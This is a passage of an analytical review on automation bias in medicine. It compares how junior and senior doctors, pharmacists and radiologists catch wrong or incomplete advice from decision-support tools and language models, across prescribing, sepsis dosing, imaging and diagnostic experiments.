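Odds ratios make effects look larger than the underlying percentages do when errors are common, as they were here. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) reports that doctors averaged 48.2% correct without warnings, so they made errors in about 52% of tasks. Applied to that error rate, the odds ratios imply error rates of roughly 25% with non-interrupting warnings and 9% with interrupting ones.

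The medical students also had to answer each warning before going on, and their results were similar. They missed 49% of the dangerous drugs when they had no warnings and 8% when they had correct ones. Only 5.8% of the students had previous training in electronic prescribing, so the similarity is some reassurance that inexperience alone does not explain their results. However, the tasks were different, and the match may be partly luck.

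For the woman on warfarin, a box that the doctor has to answer would probably work better than a note beside the draft order. However, a more forceful alert could also make false alarms harder to dismiss. The students obeyed nearly two-thirds of the false alarms shown in such a box, and the near-hard stop that Strom and colleagues tested delayed needed treatment.

### GPs who changed a correct prescription

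Goddard tested 26 British general practitioners (GPs) using software that recommends a drug instead of warning about one. Each GP prescribed for 20 invented patients, saw the software's advice after each prescription, and could then change the prescription. The advice was wrong in 30% of cases. Because the GPs prescribed before seeing the advice, Goddard could distinguish automation bias from mistakes they would have made anyway.

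Overall, the advice raised the share of correct prescriptions from 50.4% to 58%. GPs changed a wrong prescription to a correct one in 13.1% of cases and a correct one to a wrong one in 5.2%.

The GPs changed a correct prescription to a wrong one in about 27 of the 520 cases, or 5.2%. They received wrong advice in 156 cases, and had probably already answered about 79 of those correctly. If all 27 changes followed wrong advice, the GPs gave up about a third of their correct prescriptions when the software disagreed with them. If all changes from wrong to correct likewise followed correct advice, that advice fixed about 38% of their wrong prescriptions.

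The GPs followed correct and incorrect advice about equally often. Goddard concludes that people may be unable to tell the two apart when they see a recommendation without supporting information.

If that is right, the value of the advice depends on how good the doctor is without it. The GPs got only half the answers right at first because Goddard had made the cases hard to leave room for improvement. A doctor who is right 90% of the time has few errors to fix and many correct answers to lose. If that doctor changed answers at the same rates as the GPs, the advice would do more harm than good when more than about 11% of it was wrong. A real doctor that accurate would probably change fewer answers, since the GPs were less likely to change the ones they felt sure of.

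The GPs became more confident after seeing the advice, including when they changed their answer. This could weaken a selective-referral rule under which doctors call a specialist when they are unsure, because even a wrong suggestion may remove some of their doubt. It would probably work better to ask doctors how sure they are before showing them the suggestion.

Too few GPs responded to the invitation for Goddard to run a planned test of time pressure, and 27 harmful changes are too few to show much about who makes them. GPs with less clinical experience changed their answers more often, but the excess of harmful changes among them could be due to chance. Unlike a doctor on a ward, the GPs also could not reread a case after seeing the advice.

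### Ranked lists of antidepressants

The experiment closest to using an AI tool that ranks drugs is on depression. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 US clinicians, 89% of them in psychiatry, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw 17 cases, five without advice and twelve with a ranked list of five drugs that supposedly came from a machine-learning model.

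The researchers had written the lists themselves and put a poor choice at the top of a third of them, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient as best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0), and each clinician's choice received the rating the experts had given that drug most often.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| No advice | 0.357 |
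| Correct advice | 0.384 |
| Wrong advice | 0.299 |
| All cases with advice | 0.356 |
| Always taking the top suggestion | 0.667 |

Wrong advice clearly lowered the score. The gain from correct advice was too small to distinguish from no gain. Overall, the two effects cancelled out, partly because the researchers had made a third of the advice wrong.

Explanations did not protect the clinicians from wrong suggestions. When a wrong suggestion came with a short list of facts from the patient's history that had supposedly led to it, the average score was 0.262. Only this type of explanation had an average score significantly below that for no advice. Language models can easily write this kind of explanation for any drug, so a hospital should not assume that an explanation will help a junior doctor spot a bad suggestion.

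The clinicians were about as confident with wrong advice (3.62 out of 5) as without advice (3.67). As with the GPs, a rule that relies on doctors noticing their own uncertainty would miss many of these errors.

The low scores are a reason for caution. A clinician who made only fair choices would have scored 0.5, well above the actual averages. Perhaps the experts' standard was too narrow for a decision on which psychiatrists often disagree. Some participants may also have answered carelessly. The researchers recruited participants online over two days and paid them with a $20 gift card. A fifth of the participants described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning, and this group chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, close to the roughly 4% expected from picking at random among 24 drugs. Careless answers would make every difference look smaller, so the harm from wrong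 advice and the benefit from correct advice may both be greater for attentive clinicians than these scores suggest.

### A recommender inside the order screen

*OrderRex clinical user testing* (Kumar, Aikens and colleagues, 2020) tested a working recommender instead of scripted advice. Forty-three physicians entered orders for five simulated cases, and the researchers randomized each case 3:2 to have the recommender or not.

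Physicians used the recommender's suggestions in 98% of the cases where they were available, and about 95% of participants thought it would be useful in their work. A panel of clinicians scored how appropriate the orders were and found no clear difference between those placed with and without the recommender (an average of 0.11 points lower per order with it, 95% confidence interval 0.41 lower to 0.20 higher). The time per case was similar. Physicians with the recommender placed about 9% more orders, with a median of 16 instead of 15. Under the review route, a specialist might have to approve some of those extra orders.

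Physicians can use a recommender heavily without accepting everything it suggests. *Physician Usage and Acceptance of a Machine Learning Recommender System* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports a closely related experiment with 34 physicians. The recommender's precision, the share of listed items that matched what the physicians wanted, was 25%, compared with 17% for manual search, so the physicians apparently passed over most of the recommender's list.

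The trial provides less evidence about safety. One dangerous antibiotic among 16 orders would barely change the average, and the orders included more than drugs. Kumar and colleagues also report their main results for all 43 physicians together rather than by grade, so the trial does not show whether junior doctors relied on the list more than senior ones.

### How often the advice was wrong

Wrong advice was far more common in these experiments than a hospital would tolerate in a product, so the overall results are a poor guide to whether a tool would help on a ward. A more useful measure is the error rate at which each tool would do as much harm as good, assuming people kept reacting to advice as they did in the experiment.

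| Experiment | Advice that was wrong | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues, errors per case | 50% | about 46% |
| Goddard, correct prescriptions | 30% | about 52% |
| Jacobs and colleagues, average score | 33% | about 32% |

The last figure is uncertain because the true gain from correct advice could be zero. But the 4% error rate in the worked example is well below all three break-even points.

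These figures are too favourable to the software, though, because every case in the student experiment contained a dangerous drug that a correct warning could identify. Most real orders are sound, and any warning about those would be a false alarm. The calculation also counts prescribing a potentially lethal drug and omitting a safe one as one error each.

People's reactions would also change, because someone who sees bad advice in every second or third case may learn to distrust it. To try to limit this, Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as the work of a different model, and Lyell and colleagues told the students that the warnings were highly accurate.

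On a ward, a tool that is nearly always right gives a doctor little reason to stay alert. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which more accurate automation led to more automation bias. A better tool would lower w, the share of wrong suggestions, but it could also lower c₁. Suppose an improved version of the example's tool made 20 errors per 1,000 suggestions instead of 40, and the doctor's catch rate fell from 50% to 22%. About 16 errors would reach the next check instead of 20, a drop of only about a fifth, although the tool made half as many errors.

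A doctor on a ward also knows the patient and is accountable for the result, which could raise c₁, but may be more rushed, which could lower it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* raises a similar concern about an experiment in which 12 of 40 suggestions to radiologists were wrong. The experiment measured people's responses to advice they believed came from an AI, and the rates could be quite different for a product they use every day.

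## Junior and senior doctors given the same wrong advice

A hospital that sends orders to a senior doctor expects the senior to catch wrong advice that a junior would follow. The prescribing experiments described so far cannot show whether this is true.

In several other experiments, doctors with different amounts of experience received the same wrong advice, and the results conflict. In one, juniors resisted unsafe advice almost as well as seniors. In another, the most experienced doctors did more than twice as well as the least experienced. Most of these experiments used X-rays and scans, so applying their results to drug orders takes some inference.

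### Intensive care doctors and unsafe doses

The closest test on drugs took place on a simulated ward in London. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 British intensive care doctors through six cases each, or 228 in all. Each patient was a mannequin with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room had a vital signs monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse. Each case ran as follows:

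1. The doctor assessed the patient and chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels).
2. The doctor rated their own confidence and said whether they wanted a senior's opinion, or a second opinion if they were already senior.
3. A screen showed the AI's recommended doses and four explanations for them.
4. The doctor could change the doses and could again ask for help.
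5. The doctor said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The researchers had invented the recommendations. Four of the six were safe, and two were unsafe because they gave far too much or too little of one or both drugs. One unsafe recommendation sharply increased the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. The first case was always safe, so that the doctors would start with some trust in the tool. The researchers told them the tool had done well on past records but nobody had yet tested it prospectively.

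The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Festor and colleagues counted anyone with less than five years' experience in intensive care as junior. Junior doctors stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations and senior doctors stopped 83%.

These figures are slightly inconsistent, because a group with juniors at 79% and seniors at 83% can't average 83%. In the paper, 55% of the doctors are seniors, which means 21 seniors and 17 juniors. The table shows the counts that best match the published percentages.

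| | Juniors | Seniors | All, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cases | 34 | 42 | 76 |
| Stopped | 79% (27) | 83% (35) | 83% (63) |
| Stopped, or asked for help | 94% (32) | 91% (38) | 92% (70) |

The two groups add up to 62 stops, or 82%, so the mismatch is probably a single case. The published p-value for the difference between juniors and seniors, 0.11, is harder to explain, since a standard test on these counts gives about 0.66. With either p-value, the difference could easily be due to chance. But the counts are compatible with a range from a 14-point advantage for juniors to a 22-point advantage for seniors, so the experiment doesn't show that the two groups are equally good.

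The paper's abstract reports that clinicians rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations. That figure includes seven cases in which the doctor did not stop the advice but wanted another opinion, which no senior gave. Festor and colleagues assume that a senior would most likely have rejected the advice. That is plausible, but these cases had already misled one doctor. If seniors had caught only 30% of them, the same rate as the misled specialist in the worked example, the total would be 86%.

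Juniors asked for a second opinion far more often than seniors (70% against 28%). If those requests count as catches, juniors caught the wrong advice slightly more often (94% against 91%), though this difference could be due to chance.

In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Only two of the 38 doctors changed their decisions, both of them juniors who had planned to stop an unsafe dose. None of the doctors who had accepted the unsafe dose changed their minds when the nurse challenged them.

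Doctors who refused the unsafe advice may still have moved towards it. After unsafe advice, the vasopressor dose shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. For scale, the first doses of 19 of the same doctors differed from the group average by only 0.04 (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*). Fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice (40 ml per hour) than after safe advice (80 ml per hour). With direct order entry, a dose that has moved part of the way towards a bad suggestion could reach the patient.

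### Stopping advice that was safe

A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, which is far more than a hospital would accept. The earlier formula for the share of rejections that are correct gives an idea of what the same behaviour would mean on a ward. If 5% of the advice were unsafe, the share would be:

0.05 × 0.83 / (0.05 × 0.83 + 0.95 × 0.29) ≈ 0.13

About 13% of stops would then concern unsafe advice, compared with 59% in the experiment.

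A senior review that stops this much safe advice is worth having only if a wrong order does far more harm than a needless change. If 4% of suggestions are wrong, as in the worked example, and juniors and seniors stop unsafe advice at the rates in the table and safe advice 29% of the time, the harm must be more than 28 times as great. For the better specialist in the example, the threshold was 3.4 times. The threshold of 28 should be higher still, because the calculation optimistically assumes that seniors catch 83% of the errors that juniors miss.

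However, many of the stops may have been reasonable disagreement. Nobody knows the ideal dose of fluid or vasopressor for a particular patient with sepsis, and the doctors' first fluid doses differed from the group average by a mean of 217 ml per hour. A doctor who wanted to give much less fluid had a reason to stop a "safe" recommendation. Mislabelled cases probably explain only a little of the 29%, since doctors in a pilot agreed with the researchers' labels 93% of the time. The researchers had explained that a doctor could disagree with a dose without considering it dangerous, but stopping the machine had no downside for participants, so some may have done it simply because they preferred their own dose. Swapping one acceptable dose for another does little harm, so the ratio of 28 is less worrying.

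Experienced doctors also disagree widely about treatment for sepsis. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave difficult written cases to 228 US critical care physicians, 92% of whom had at least five years' experience in intensive care. Without advice, they chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case from 14 to 16 options. Only 47% of their choices were ones that a panel of five specialists had rated best. The panel's members rated 28 of the 88 treatments so differently that they had to discuss them.

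Some of the physicians saw a single recommendation from a real AI model, which did poorly on these cases. If they had always followed it, 32% of their choices would have been optimal. Instead, 56% were, though the improvement over working without advice could be due to chance. They chose the exact recommended plan 27% of the time, compared with 8% among physicians without advice, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones. But when the advice was poor, they often chose a similar plan instead, such as the same fluid with a different vasopressor decision, and those plans were much more likely to be optimal than less similar ones.

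Sivaraman and colleagues think that an unexpected recommendation made the physicians reconsider the patient. If so, a reviewer who can only approve or reject an order benefits less from experience, because these physicians did best when they could adjust the plan.

### What the doctors looked at

In the London experiment, eye-tracking glasses recorded where doctors looked after the recommendation appeared. Nagendran and colleagues counted an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. Doctors fixated on each explanation 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group.

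The doctors did not look back at the chart, monitor or patient any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They had already chosen their own doses, so they could probably tell without investigating further that a recommendation was very different. A doctor who sees a draft order first has no dose of their own to compare it with.

Each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they could hardly have helped doctors tell the difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a good explanation is useless. Doctors' ratings of how helpful they found the explanations did not match how much they had looked at them, so asking doctors is a poor test of whether explanations help. Only six of the 19 doctors with usable recordings were senior, too few to compare senior and junior doctors.

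### Radiologists and other doctors reading images

Experience made a much larger difference in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues), the experiment mentioned earlier in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious it looks, after seeing a category they believed came from an AI system.

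| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see no reason to involve a senior doctor. When the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right. Some of the drop may be due to harder mammograms, since the correct and wrong suggestions were for different images.

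These figures are also stricter than a catch rate, because a radiologist who rejected the suggested category but chose another wrong one still counted as wrong. A doctor in the sepsis simulation only had to stop the dose. In the checking model, anyone who rejects a bad order is assumed to replace it with a good one, but these radiologists may often have rejected the wrong category without choosing the right one.

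*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a smaller experiment, compared how the same nine readers checked brain scans for bulging arteries with and without AI. In some scans, the software marked a harmless variation. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without the software and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but the pattern resembles the one for mammograms.

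*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) also found that specialists did better than other doctors, though by a smaller margin. Its participants were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal or emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but have less training in it. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases, two of them with wrong advice.

Wrong advice misled 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors in both of the cases where it was given, while 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other doctors got both cases right. Everyone else got one of the two right, so radiologists were correct in about 50% of the cases with wrong advice and the other doctors in about 38%.

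The researchers labelled the advice as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist, and the label made no clear difference to the doctors' accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice labelled as AI as worse, but it misled them just as much. This fits the earlier concern that a colleague's signature on an order can mislead the specialist who reviews it.

Specialists can also miss what the software misses. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The median share of AI-missed cancers that the readers found fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The equivalent in prescribing would be an omission error.

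More experienced doctors may reject more advice overall, including good advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) reports how ear doctors responded when an accurate AI tool gave a different diagnosis from their first one. Professors accepted the AI's answer in 66% of cases, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%. But when professors rejected it, their final diagnosis was correct in only 11 of 26 cases. Across all the doctors, AI support corrected 384 errors and introduced 46. A senior reviewer who was equally sceptical of a good drug recommender would reject many good suggestions.

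### Junior anaesthetists with a language model

The studies so far have concentrated on wrong advice, but juniors may also have the most to gain from correct advice. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies; 88 dealt with diagnosis and only 26 with treatment. They suggest that less experienced clinicians may benefit most from AI and also be most likely to accept its mistakes. They offer this as a hypothesis because the studies defined experience differently.

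*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which all the advice was correct. Marking the relevant area on the X-ray improved accuracy by 5.7% among internal medicine and emergency doctors. The 3.4% improvement among radiologists could be due to chance.

*Bridging the experience gap* (Yang, Zhang and Wang, 2026), an anaesthetics study from Guangzhou, measured both the benefit and the risk of AI advice. It randomized 32 trainees with one to three years' experience to work through 20 written scenarios either alone or with the language model DeepSeek-R1. Trainees with the model wrote their own plan, read its advice and then revised the plan. Sixteen anaesthetists with more than 15 years' experience answered the same questions without AI.

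| Average score out of 100 | Juniors alone | Juniors with AI | Seniors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62 | 86 | 92 |
| Safety | 71 | 90 | 94 |

Junior doctors with AI closed most of the accuracy gap with senior doctors. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between these juniors and the seniors, although the seniors' true advantage could be as large as 15 points. The juniors improved most in hemodynamics (managing blood pressure and circulation) and pharmacology, and least in airway management.

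In five of the 20 scenarios, the researchers had planted an error in the model's advice. The juniors noticed few of them:

- Wrong doses: 11 of 32 (34%)
- Missed contraindications, meaning reasons why this patient should not have the treatment: 9 of 32 (28%)
- A wrong description of how quickly a drug acts and wears off: 2 of 16 (12.5%)

That makes 22 of 80, or about 28%. The paper also lists detection rates of 88% to 94% for the seniors, but it is unclear what those mean, because the seniors worked without AI and had no wrong advice to detect. The rates may show how often they avoided the same mistakes in their own plans, which is a different skill from noticing someone else's. The researchers had also designed the errors so that a senior would spot them easily and a junior might not.

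The juniors' high safety score is hard to reconcile with so many missed errors. They missed an average of 3.6 errors each but lost only about 10 of the 100 points for safety. Even if they scored full marks in every other scenario, their plans with a missed error must have averaged at least 2.3 points out of 5. Many of the planted errors may never have made it into the final plans, or the graders may have been lenient.

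The average score can therefore hide a serious risk. A junior doctor whose plans improve in 15 scenarios but who then gives a drug in milligrams instead of micrograms in another would still score well overall.

### How obvious the error was

The results for wrong advice range widely, although the studies measured slightly different things.

| Study | What counted as resisting wrong advice | Less experienced | More experienced |
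|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | Stopping an unsafe dose | 79% | 83% |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2021 | Correct diagnosis | 38% | 50% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct BI-RADS category | 20% | 46% |
| Yang and colleagues | Noticing a planted error | 28% | No comparable figure |

One likely reason is that some errors were easier to see. The unsafe doses in the sepsis simulation were deliberately extreme, so the 17% that doctors let through is probably a minimum. In the chest X-ray experiment, wrong advice did the most damage when the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where doctors often miss things anyway.

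A large error can still be hard to notice. The dosing errors in the advice given to the anaesthetists included confusing micrograms with milligrams, a thousandfold mistake, and the juniors missed about two-thirds of the dosing errors. The intensive care doctors compared two recommended doses with two they had just chosen, but the anaesthetists had asked the model for a detailed answer in bullet points, where one wrong unit could easily be overlooked.

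Prescribing trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to the woman on warfarin would be one of the harder errors to notice, because it is a standard drug at a normal dose and the reason not to give it is elsewhere in her record. The closest match in these studies is probably advice that missed a contraindication, such as a severely narrowed heart valve. The junior doctors noticed 28% of those errors, so the 79% from the sepsis simulation would be an optimistic estimate of c₁ for an error like this.

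### Familiarity with the task

All the doctors in the sepsis simulation had worked in intensive care for at least two months, and the cases were common ones such as pneumonia and urinary infection. Even the juniors could tell roughly what dose was reasonable, so this may be why they did nearly as well as the seniors. The five-year cut-off also meant that doctors with four years in intensive care counted as juniors. An inexperienced radiologist may have a much weaker sense of which category a mammogram belongs in.

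Radiologists did better than other doctors on chest X-rays, which also fits this explanation. This suggests that a reviewer's experience with the particular decision matters more than seniority.

Specialists still followed wrong advice about half the time in both the mammogram and chest X-ray experiments, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Experienced doctors may also miss more than they realize. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases of collapsed lung with AI help.

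Experience does not seem to help doctors much when the treatment is new. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) asked 105 doctors with an average of 13 years' experience to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented drug. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as not very sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered.

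The doctors saw the result after every decision, so they could have found this out. Instead, they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 70 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50. They left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to see how many would have recovered without the drug.

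A hospital should therefore be cautious about expecting doctors to learn from experience when to distrust a tool. Doctors on a ward see results later and less clearly than in this experiment, and they seldom learn what would have happened if they had ordered something else.

### Permission to ask for help

Of these drug and imaging experiments, only the sepsis simulation explicitly counted requests for a senior opinion. Juniors stopped 79% of the unsafe doses even when these requests are excluded, so the option to ask a senior can't alone explain the high catch rate. It does explain why juniors did slightly better than seniors when requests count as catches.

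Junior and senior doctors combined asked for another opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, 57% after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice. But if 5% of advice were unsafe, as in the earlier calculation, only about 8% of the requests made after seeing advice would concern unsafe advice, so requests would be just slightly better than chance at identifying dangerous orders.

The juniors may have gained most of their protection just by asking for help often. On the reconstructed counts, they failed to stop seven unsafe doses and asked for help with five of them (71%), almost the same as their overall rate of 70%. There are very few cases, but nothing in them suggests that juniors recognized when they were about to make a mistake.

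At that rate, 1,000 orders from juniors would produce about 700 requests, compared with 200 referrals in the earlier example of selective referral. Intensive care patients are unusually ill, so juniors on an ordinary ward would probably ask less often. They might also ask less often because a real request can mean ringing a consultant at three in the morning and waiting for an answer while the patient gets worse. In the simulation, a doctor only had to say yes to a researcher's question.

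Festor and colleagues conclude that some tools may be suitable for junior doctors only if they can get senior advice. A hospital that applies this rule to direct order entry would have to make asking for advice almost as easy as it was in the simulation, for example with a button next to the signature that sends the order to a pharmacist. It would also need enough pharmacists to answer.

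## Language-model advice checked by one doctor or by a second

In most of the experiments so far, the advice was only a warning, a dose or a category, but a language model can write a whole plan in confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions a plausible but untested concern that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, because the wording can sound more confident than the answer warrants.

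Several studies have given a language model's advice to one doctor, and a few have used a more experienced reviewer. Nearly all are about diagnoses, general treatment plans or written notes. Only the study of pharmacists, described last, measured errors in drug orders.

### Doctors trained to question AI

Hospitals would have less need for a second approval if training could teach junior doctors to spot bad advice. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

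The doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and their normal references if they wished. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group each answer came from scored its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next diagnostic steps.

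Doctors who were offered correct advice averaged 84.9%, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

That gap is an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered performance by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. The drop was probably larger for doctors who read the bad advice, since, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

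In the trial, the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time with correct advice and 76.1% of the time with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. On the same assumption, doctors got the diagnosis right in roughly 54% to 62% of the cases with errors. This is close to the 50% catch rate in the worked example, though for a different task.

Every doctor in the trial worked with AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice that one group missed rather than harm from bad advice. Every doctor had also been trained, and the training may have helped, but it clearly did not fully protect them from bad advice.

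Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source has this effect. If they are right, the trial does not show a weakness specific to AI. Testing the objection properly would require a third group that received the same errors from a textbook or a colleague. The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues came close to this design, and it found that labelling the wrong advice as AI or human made little difference.

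The objection makes little difference to a hospital deciding who should confirm AI-drafted orders, because the errors would reach the doctor either way. But it does raise a problem for specialist review, because a specialist who wrongly rejects a sound order also gives the junior doctor wrong information, which the junior doctor will probably accept.

The same group then tried to reduce the problem in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families scored each recommendation, and the rating was their average score. Doctors who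 saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

A hospital could use a rating like this to decide which orders go to a specialist. The rating has an advantage over the confidence score in MANANA, the epilepsy system, because it came from three models rather than five versions of one. But the researchers inserted the errors by hand, so the three models had no particular reason to make the same ones. Models may be worse at flagging a mistake that they would all have made. The trial also can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark figure.

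### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Many medical AI tools now cite their sources so that a doctor can check the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what doctors do with those citations. They built a system called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook before it answers. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the doctor:

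1. chose an answer alone;
2. saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and judged whether each passage supported the answer;
3. kept or changed the original choice.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 correct ones. The published counts also allow a breakdown by whether CORA was right:

| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 644 | 92 |
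| Doctor correct before seeing the answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Doctor correct after seeing the answer | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

The doctors caught 34% of CORA's errors, although they had known the correct answer to 52% of those questions. They also gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, a false-rejection rate of about 10%. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, so having a doctor confirm its answers made the final answers slightly less accurate.

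Rejecting correct advice looks more harmful on an exam than it is in practice, because anyone who rejects the correct option must pick a wrong one. A doctor who rejects a sound antibiotic will often choose another sound one.

If doctors kept reacting this way, CORA would do as much harm as good when about 47% of its answers were wrong, which is similar to the break-even points in the prescribing experiments. CORA was wrong in only 12.5% of decisions.

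Doctors' responses to CORA's advice depended heavily on whether they judged its citations supportive. When doctors had started with a wrong answer and CORA was right, they switched to the correct answer in 77% of cases if they had judged at least one citation supportive, and in 34% if they had not. When doctors had started with the correct answer and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) if they had judged at least one citation supportive, and in 23 of 25 (92%) if they had not.

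These last two groups are very small. The confidence intervals run from 79% to 100% and from 17% to 53%, so the difference is probably real but could be much smaller than 57 points. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. A doctor who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to see support in a passage, in which case the doubt caused both the rating and the change of answer.

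There are other reasons not to rely too much on the exact figures. Doctors always answered twice, so some of the improvement may come from reconsidering the question. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an older open-weight model chosen because a hospital could run it on its own computers. The same system scored 93.0% with GPT-5 on a larger set of these questions. A stronger model would give doctors fewer wrong answers, but the study does not show that they would be better at rejecting those that remain.

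Chanda and colleagues point out that a source can cover the right disease and the right drug without establishing that the answer is correct. This can easily happen in prescribing. A tool that recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for the woman on warfarin could cite a genuine guideline that lists the drug for urinary infections. The doctor would open the guideline, find the drug there and sign the order, with nothing in the passage to show that this patient takes warfarin.

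Doctors may copy AI less in real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial that compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, though PreA was meant to assist consultations, not to draft orders for signature. The notes also provide no evidence that PreA improved treatment decisions.

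### What the draft leaves out

The studies so far mostly concern wrong advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) found that missing advice was the larger danger. Their benchmark, which they expanded in 2026, includes 100 cases based on real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice, and 1,000 variants of those cases that change details that should not affect the answer.

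The researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take in each case, 4,249 in all. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated how appropriate each action was and how much harm would result from doing it wrongly or leaving it out. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

Across 20 language models and four AI tools made for clinicians, following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused such harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

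These are ratings of potential harm, not injuries to patients. The automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the model implied it but didn't state it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide anyway. The cases came from outpatient care, so rates for hospital drug orders could be quite different.

Still, omissions are a particular problem for both the direct route and the review route, because in each someone approves what is on the screen. Suppose the woman on warfarin has bacteria that resist the other antibiotics. The tool sensibly drafts trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and a lower dose of warfarin, but not the repeat INR tests that the combination requires. The doctor examines both orders, finds nothing wrong with either and signs. A pharmacist who then reviews the same two orders can approve them for the same reason.

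To find the missing test, a reviewer has to work out what the patient needs and compare that with the draft. The checking model can include this. Let m be the share of drafts that lack something important, M the average harm if nobody adds it, and a₁ and a₂ the chances that the treating doctor and the specialist notice. The expected harm from omissions is then:

m(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)M

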